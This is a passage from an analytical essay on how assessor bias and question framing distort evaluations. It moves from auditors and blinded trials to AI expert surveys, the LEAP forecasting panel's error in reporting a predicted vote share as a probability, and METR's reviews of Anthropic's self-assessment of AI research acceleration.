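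The bias varied widely between trials. In six of the 21, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the 36% average as a correction. The bias looked larger where scoring needed more judgment, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The bias also had no clear link with how involved the assessor was in the trial, though one would expect a link if enthusiasm were the cause. Both results are weak evidence because there were so few trials.

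Broader reviews mostly agree that unblinded assessors bias results when the outcomes are subjective. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) found that blinding assessors had a negligible effect when it pooled studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, but that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects in studies of subjective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) examined trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, and concluded with moderate certainty that a lack of blinding probably makes treatments look better than they are.

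In a 2006 forensic science study, Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and two colleagues arranged for five experienced fingerprint examiners each to receive a pair of prints they had judged to be a match about five years earlier. The examiners didn't recognise the prints. They were told that the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings. Three now decided that the prints didn't match, one decided that there wasn't enough information to tell, and one stood by the original verdict.

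Five people is a tiny sample, and the suggestion was much stronger than an examiner would normally meet. Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) later gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a real rape case without telling them anything about the case. The original analysts had known about other evidence against a suspect and had concluded that they couldn't exclude him. Of the 17, one agreed, 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. Knowing the background may not be the only reason the original analysts differed from most of the 17, but the disagreement among the 17 themselves shows how much room for judgment a laboratory test can leave.

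### Reputation, liability and the rules for accountants

Auditors also have reasons to be honest. An auditor who signs false accounts can lose clients, pay damages or lose the right to practise. Companies that want investors to believe their figures also have a reason to hire a firm those investors trust. On this view, the market can discipline auditors even though their clients pay them.

The auditors in the experiment by Moore and colleagues had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice. (The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.) They rejected the proposed accounts almost three-quarters of the time. Moore and colleagues suggest that fear of being associated with their old firm made the auditors more suspicious, but the cases were also deliberately borderline, and the consent form's title, which included "Auditor independence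 and bias", may also have had an effect. Even if fear made the auditors stricter overall, it didn't close the gap between those who worked for the company and those who worked for the investor.

In Gujarat the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate and void all its other reports, but this was a weak threat because almost nobody checked the readings. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but plants that only needed a clean report had a reason to look for an auditor known for leniency. They think reputation should be a better check on auditors in markets with a few large firms, but note that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without a regulator.

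Some credit rating agencies take their fees from the companies they rate, and others from investors. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared ratings of the same companies from one agency of each kind. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Audit regulators have mostly let companies choose their own auditors, but have tried to limit the relationship in other ways, such as restricting the consulting and other services an accounting firm can sell to a company it audits. The evidence on whether fees for these services affect auditors' judgment is mixed. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies paying their auditors more for other services showed more signs of having managed their reported profits. In the same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found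 no significant link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling company might not survive. Both findings could be right, because a public warning exposes an auditor to more scrutiny than leniency about some accounting estimates does. But the fees were not assigned at random, so companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from the rest in other ways.

Another idea is to make companies change auditors every few years, before the two sides grow too close. Three former heads of the American securities regulator testified in favour of this after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but Congress left it out of the 2002 reform. The main objection is that a new auditor has to learn the client's books from scratch. Italy has required rotation for decades, and Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in the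 first three years after a change than later. Results were more encouraging in China, where Clive Lennox and colleagues (2014) studied a rule that replaced the partner in charge instead of the whole firm. Auditors demanded more corrections to the accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first.

Under Gujarat's old system, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, but auditors still misreported more than a quarter of the readings. Rotating auditors may weaken their loyalty to a particular client, but the next client can still choose a lenient one.

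### What carries over to AI

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because pollution has a legal limit and a standard way of measuring it. If an auditor reported a reading just under the limit, and a college found twice as much at the same chimney ten days later, the regulator had good reason to doubt the auditor. If two teams test whether a model can help with a cyberattack and only one finds that it can, one team may be biased, or they may have used different prompts, tools and time limits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for evaluating AI as still maturing, and the bodies that would set standards and accredit evaluators as only beginning to form.

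This makes some parts of the reform easier to copy than others. A regulator could already assign evaluators at random and pay them from a pool. But an accuracy bonus needs a trusted second measurement. Without one, it would mostly reward evaluators for testing models the way the re-checkers do.

Loose standards also leave more room for bias that judges don't notice. The hired psychologists differed more on the scale that relied more on their judgment, and blinding has its clearest effects on subjective outcomes. By analogy, a count of completed hacking tasks should be fairly resistant to bias, while a verdict that a model gives "no meaningful help" to someone making a pathogen is more like deciding whether angina has improved. Nobody has repeated these experiments with AI evaluators, so the size of any bias is unknown. The commercial stakes are far higher than in most of the studies, but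 far more outsiders are also looking for mistakes.

The clustering of readings just below the limit might also be a useful warning sign, because it was visible before anyone re-checked a plant. But seeing such a pattern requires many results and a numerical limit. Outsiders have little chance of spotting one when a company publishes only a handful of results for each model and states its threshold in words.

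The largest difference is who writes the questions. Gujarat's auditors couldn't choose which pollutants to measure, nor could the psychologists choose the scales they used. Kalkar and colleagues write that leading AI companies largely control what an evaluation covers, who carries it out and who pays. Copying Gujarat's rules on hiring and payment would still leave the companies in control of the questions.

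## Expert surveys on AI progress and risk

People who want to know when AI might outperform human workers, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, often turn to surveys of experts. The researchers who write these surveys usually also decide how to combine the answers, which number to put in the summary and what to call it. Nobody can check a forecast about 2050 until 2050, whereas in Gujarat a second team could measure a factory's chimney emissions again.

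### Tasks and occupations

The best-known of these surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

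Some respondents estimated when machines working without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although one would expect similar dates because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap had also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

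Grace and her co-authors say they don't know what accounts for the 69-year difference, but they suggest several possibilities in the preprint of their paper (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named another that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some may also have assumed that an occupation involves physical work, or that employers would have to adopt the technology, although they were told to ignore adoption. The questions differed in too many ways for this to be a clean split-ballot experiment, so nobody can attribute the difference to a single word.

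AI Impacts ran a cleaner comparison of question formats. Half the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the question about tasks, the forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years in one format and 34 in the other, or about 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally. That is reasonable, but it means the combined date of 2047 depends partly on their decision.

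Wording doesn't always matter this much. When AI Impacts added an example about biased AI systems to a question on how far society should prioritise safety research, the answers didn't change.

Grace and colleagues' survey produced two dates for advanced AI, 2047 when it asked about tasks and 2116 when it asked about occupations, so people can quote whichever date suits their argument. The abstract reports both, which lets readers see the problem. If Grace and colleagues had asked only about tasks, their results would have given them no reason to doubt the 2047 date.

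### The 5% chance of extinction

Headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts had used four questions to ask about such outcomes. Each respondent was meant to answer one about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and then one of three about extinction, chosen at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
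|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming that machines will one day do every task better than people | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by humans' inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The question about losing control has the highest median, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, much as a branch on the fault tree did for car trouble. But the doubling from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps to 10% as soon as half of them say at least 10%. The share who did so was 47% for AI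 advances in general and 51% for loss of control.

The headlines also simplified the questions. All three extinction questions included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the 5% was for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expect AI to end in disaster. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines better than humans at everything would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer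 to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and that funders should pay for a careful analysis of each risk instead. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that nobody had specified how human extinction would happen.

Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which comes from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has made catastrophe from AI one of its main concerns. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents. These are reasons to think the funders didn't sway the result, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

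Grace's strongest evidence is about who answered the survey. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, so worried researchers could in principle have dominated the results. But the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer on extinction was still 5%.

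Grace points out that the four versions produced similar answers, which addresses part of Dietterich's objection to the framing. Only the question about long-run effects told people to assume that the machines would exist, and the median was no lower without that assumption, though the same people answered both kinds of question and may have wanted to be consistent. But one team wrote all four versions, and none of the versions made respondents work through how a catastrophe would happen. Randomly assigning one team's wordings can't show what another team would have asked. A better test would use questions that Grace and Dietterich wrote together, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration.

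AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. The FAQ promised the results "soon", but AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published them.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, found a much larger wording effect in a test included in a 2023 report on existential risk. According to Grace and colleagues, the respondents were college graduates from the general public, not AI specialists.

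One version of the question asked respondents for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. The other version first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

The format and the examples changed together, so either could be responsible. People asked for a percentage tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The lightning example works more like the scales in the television experiment, by making very small numbers seem normal. The median answer was 50 times smaller than the lightning figure, so people may have taken lightning as their idea of "unlikely" and gone well below it.

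Grace doubts that the effect undermines the AI Impacts survey, because someone who believed the risk was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than the rest, though their numbers should be lower if further thought led people to see 5% as a mistake. Grace adds that nobody seems to have reproduced the effect, and that the tiny answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

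These are fair points, but they don't show that 5% is right either. In the same 2023 report, AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38%. So well-informed groups can differ by a factor of eight even without a change in question format. The "1 in X" version needs testing with AI researchers, who are used to small probabilities and may be harder to influence.

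### Predicting a panel's vote

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts for the first three rounds and reported on them in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

For one question, they wrote three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher, though not quickly. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robots do the dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work and can write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

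The panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. But Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% as a probability, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

A share of votes isn't a probability. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, but it is unlikely to be 55%. For the LEAP question, the share an expert should expect is

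s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the chance that progress really is rapid, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b is the share who would choose it anyway if it weren't.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to see it even if it doesn't, because people disagree about what AI can do. The expected share of the panel that sees rapid progress is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, so the expert's correct answer to the question is 36%. A reader who takes that for a probability will overestimate the expert's confidence in rapid progress.

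The same formula shows how little a predicted share of 23% reveals about what an expert believes:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Chance of rapid progress that gives an expected share of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The share is sure to equal the probability only if the whole panel will agree and be right. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. An expert should give the average, 36%, to minimize the expected squared error, but 20%, the more likely of the two results, to minimize the expected absolute error. titotal (2025) makes these points with a similar example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, and doubts that people halfway through a long survey would do the calculation.

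David Mathers, a forecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. If others read it in different ways, the average combines answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate those answers.

### The defence and the correction

The institute asked about votes because it wants to score its panelists' accuracy. A vote can be held in 2030 on whether AI progress was "rapid", while no official ruling will exist to score against. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the method separates a panelist's quirks from the group's view. A panelist who would call any future "rapid" can still make a useful prediction about how everyone else will vote.

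titotal accepted the case for questions that someone can score, but replied that a single number can't reveal both what an expert thinks about AI and what they think about the panel. An expert who is sure progress will be slow but expects the panel to vote at random could give the same answer as one who expects a coin-toss between slow and rapid progress and trusts the panel completely. The remedy would be to ask for the expert's own probability first and for the prediction about the panel separately.

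The mistake affected one of the 18 questions. Karger said the report had five main findings, each based on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the mistake didn't invalidate the rest. But this question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know, and the institute had featured the 23% figure in its announcement.

Bouchard (2025) raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* on 20 November, ten days after the report came out. By 2 December the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Older copies still give the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

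Outsiders found the error because the institute had printed the full question in an appendix. The framers had been harder to convince, and one of the report's authors at first defended presenting the numbers as probabilities, promising only to add that each scenario was the "best match" of the three. That reaction resembles the case of the speakers who couldn't hear the ambiguity in their own sentences.

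Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) later used the same scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but asked respondents for their own probability of each. AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16% on average, and economists gave it 14%. Both figures are below 23%, as one would expect if predicted votes overstate a low probability. But this study surveyed different people some months later, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

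### Were the scenarios too fast?

The correction didn't address Bouchard's separate complaint that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, with no option for AI that barely improved. Panelists might have taken the slow scenario as a sensible minimum and adjusted their expectations upwards. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even that level by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000.

The report's author replied that a world with less progress would still match the slow scenario best, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought the answers themselves were reassuring. He argued that panelists would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had found it too ambitious.

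Bouchard answered that if the slow scenario had received 95%, people could equally have said that the framing hadn't swayed the panelists. An argument that fits any result can't show that the question was sound. Measuring the effect of the framing would require giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question. Bouchard is right about this, and the institute says it is testing framing within LEAP.

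Bouchard's view of AI has held up less well. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd concluded that most forecasters had expected too little progress.

LEAP's panelists have raised their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters again forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, as they had in the summer of 2025, using a scale on which electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are in the direction Todd describes, though they don't prove that the earlier forecasts were too low.

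The same round, in spring 2026, shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

So the criticism that the scenarios described progress that was too fast now looks weak for software, though these results are little evidence about the household robots in the slow scenario. If the scenarios did nudge panelists towards expecting more progress, they may have made the panelists' answers more accurate, but only by luck, and the question would still have been leading.

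### Who settles a forecast

Someone has to decide how each forecast turned out. Once a benchmark has been chosen, there is little dispute about the score, but it is harder to judge whether AI progress was "rapid" or whether a system is generally intelligent.

On some forecasting sites, including Manifold, the person who creates a question usually also decides how it is resolved. This is quick, and the creator knows what the question was supposed to mean. But suppose the question is whether AI will write a hit song this year, and a song that a musician wrote with heavy help from AI reaches number one. The result then depends on how the creator interprets "write", and the creator may have publicly predicted one of the answers or have a stake in it. Detailed rules published in advance reduce this discretion, though they can't cover every case.

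Organisations can keep some of the same discretion. One LEAP question is about the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI. Under the rule given in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the answer will come from a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or from a similar study chosen by a panel that the institute appoints. The choice of study could matter a great deal. When panelists made their forecasts, they saw a current figure of 2%, from an early version of the research. A later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 is therefore nine times the figure panelists saw but only about four times the revised one.

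Letting the panel vote moves the decision from the question writer to the people who made the forecasts. A panelist who predicted in 2025 that few colleagues would choose "rapid" has a reason not to choose it in 2030. One vote among hundreds hardly matters, but confirmation bias could affect many panelists in the same direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer questions solve only part of this problem. In the spring 2026 round, it asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. Unlike the 23%, this is a real probability, but the panel still judges the answer. The institute's summary also gives two different standards, comparing AI with a professional at the 90th percentile in the main text and with the best human performance in a footnote. A panelist could reasonably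 vote yes under one standard and no under the other.

Sometimes a forecast is to be judged by a panel that doesn't exist. METR (2025) worked with the institute on forecasts of whether AI would speed up AI research. They compared models' performance by what a "theoretical" panel of experts would conclude about the models' economic value. Among the forecasters, experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. If nobody ever convenes such a panel, it will be hard to say which group was closer.

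The institute has also asked superforecasters when AI will beat them on ForecastBench, its own benchmark of forecasting ability. It wrote the question, runs the test that will settle it and summarised the replies. Good Judgment, the company that runs the superforecaster programme, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post had lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has its own interest here, since it promotes human superforecasters working alongside AI.

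In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Whether that suspension counts as such a restriction could depend on the word "initial".

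The institute decided that the order didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. This was a fair reading of a rule the institute had written beforehand, and it explained its decision publicly. But if the question had been about restricting access instead of release, the order might have settled it within two days. Anyone who quotes the 50% as the chance of a government restricting a powerful AI model is reading it too broadly, because the question was only about restricting release.

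## When a company judges whether it has crossed its own threshold

Forecasters can wait until 2030 to learn whether AI progress was rapid, but a developer that has promised to act at a certain threshold has to decide whether it has crossed it every time it builds a more capable model. The developer usually makes that decision itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this twice in 2026. Both times it judged whether its models could automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the evaluation group METR reviewed its answer.

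Developers watch for this ability because its effects could compound. A model that helps them work faster lets them build its successor sooner, and that successor could then speed up work on the next model. Each round would leave less time to test a model before a stronger one replaced it.

### Sixteen colleagues

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. The company argued that the risk of any of them causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, in AI or another field, was very low. It focused on AI research, the field it understands best, and treated it as an early proxy for the rest. Most of its tests of the ability to automate research were no longer useful because the models had reached the top of the scale. So it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated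 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people answered "unlikely" and five didn't. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify their answers. It concluded that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or rated the model lower on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

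Anthropic had therefore defined the threshold, worded the question, chosen the respondents from among its own employees and interpreted their answers. METR, which saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, found problems at almost every step.

One of the most serious problems was the answer scale. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 16 people saw a 1% chance or a 45% chance, but only 1% would support concluding that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

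METR was less troubled by the survey's wording. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and it opened by describing staff's answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. METR thought the title and opening could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out, though the opening line is even-handed and METR didn't object to telling staff the survey's purpose. The label above the key question was more leading, since it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". People who answered the television survey assumed that whoever wrote the scale knew what was normal. Anthropic's staff had more reason to assume this, because the question came from their employer.

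METR also rated the follow-up a minor issue. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard. Still, even a polite follow-up can bias a result if only the people who gave one answer receive it. Some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. Nobody asked them, so Anthropic could correct only the mistakes that made the model look more capable. After the follow-up, four of the five agreed that the chance was below 50%, so a quarter of the sample had moved the same way.

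The fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but Anthropic still counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review and suggested it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

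METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out the wrong thing, a problem that better survey questions wouldn't have fixed. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, that wouldn't be full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of the model and months of public use in which no one credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer with weak evidence, which it could do because the model was still well short of the threshold.

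### Asking people how much faster they are

METR also doubted that staff can judge how AI affects their work, because of a randomised trial it had published in July 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

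Those programmers used the tools of early 2025, so the slowdown result is out of date. By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that AI speeds developers up. But the new estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. The earlier trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, though nobody knows how large the error would be with current tools.

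Anthropic's staff have reported large productivity gains. A LessWrong thread by wunan discusses a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, in which heavy users of Claude reported a median productivity improvement of 2 times and a mean of over 3. Commenters suspected that these figures were inflated. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff were saying in informal polls on the company's chat system that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

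A productivity figure needs a precise meaning before anyone can check it. When Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had made its staff four times as productive, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed a definition. The gain is fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI and instead have every technical employee able to do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

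Counting code avoids asking anyone's opinion but raises a similar problem. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what the figure would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before 2025. In every model he tried, a researcher's total output more than doubled. But this was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

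Even a real twelvefold gain in someone's own work may not speed up the research much. Suppose an experiment takes 24 hours to program and 24 hours to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the experiment takes 26 hours instead of 48, which is 1.85 times as fast. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that faster research isn't necessarily faster progress. Researchers can see immediately that they are producing more, but they often learn only later whether the work led to progress.

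### From one job to a ratio

Anthropic had revised the threshold by the time it published its second Risk Report in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to company policy, including updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

The February survey had asked about replacing one kind of employee. The version of the policy that took effect in July asks about the pace of progress, as described by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. A model now crosses the threshold when two things are true:

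- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

The new wording partly addresses METR's complaint about full automation, since a company could double its pace without automating anyone's whole job. So it isn't obviously more lenient. But the judge has more to decide, including how to measure progress, which earlier period to compare it with, and when AI began to contribute "much".

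Critics have objected more to what Anthropic promises to do about the risks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the third version of the policy abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. In February, Anthropic had said that if it lost confidence that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, it would have to write more comprehensive risk reports. If crossing a threshold has few consequences for a company, the company has less reason to deny that it has crossed it, but the public also gains less from an honest answer.

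### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A reader's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic's best tests had again stopped being informative.

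The private version gave more detail. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from this version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

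People who read only the public version couldn't tell whether the company's estimate was 1.3 or 1.97, although nothing in the wording was false. Those two estimates would warrant very different levels of attention.

On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, concluded that the company had already met it.

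### How METR measured the speed-up

METR also published a separate estimate of the speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff spent 11 weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Readers can check only part of this work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

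The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = rate of improvement since October 2025 ÷ rate of improvement before it

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
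| The same, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, from all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. It also doesn't account for uncertainty in METR's assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

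The choice of models clearly affected the figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier system card had put it at about 1.7, and that it rose to about 1.9 once METR added the company's recent internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. An outsider without access to unreleased models could therefore have reached a different verdict in good faith.

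Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR then had to work out what had caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher described trying far more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

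### Why a near miss leaves the most room

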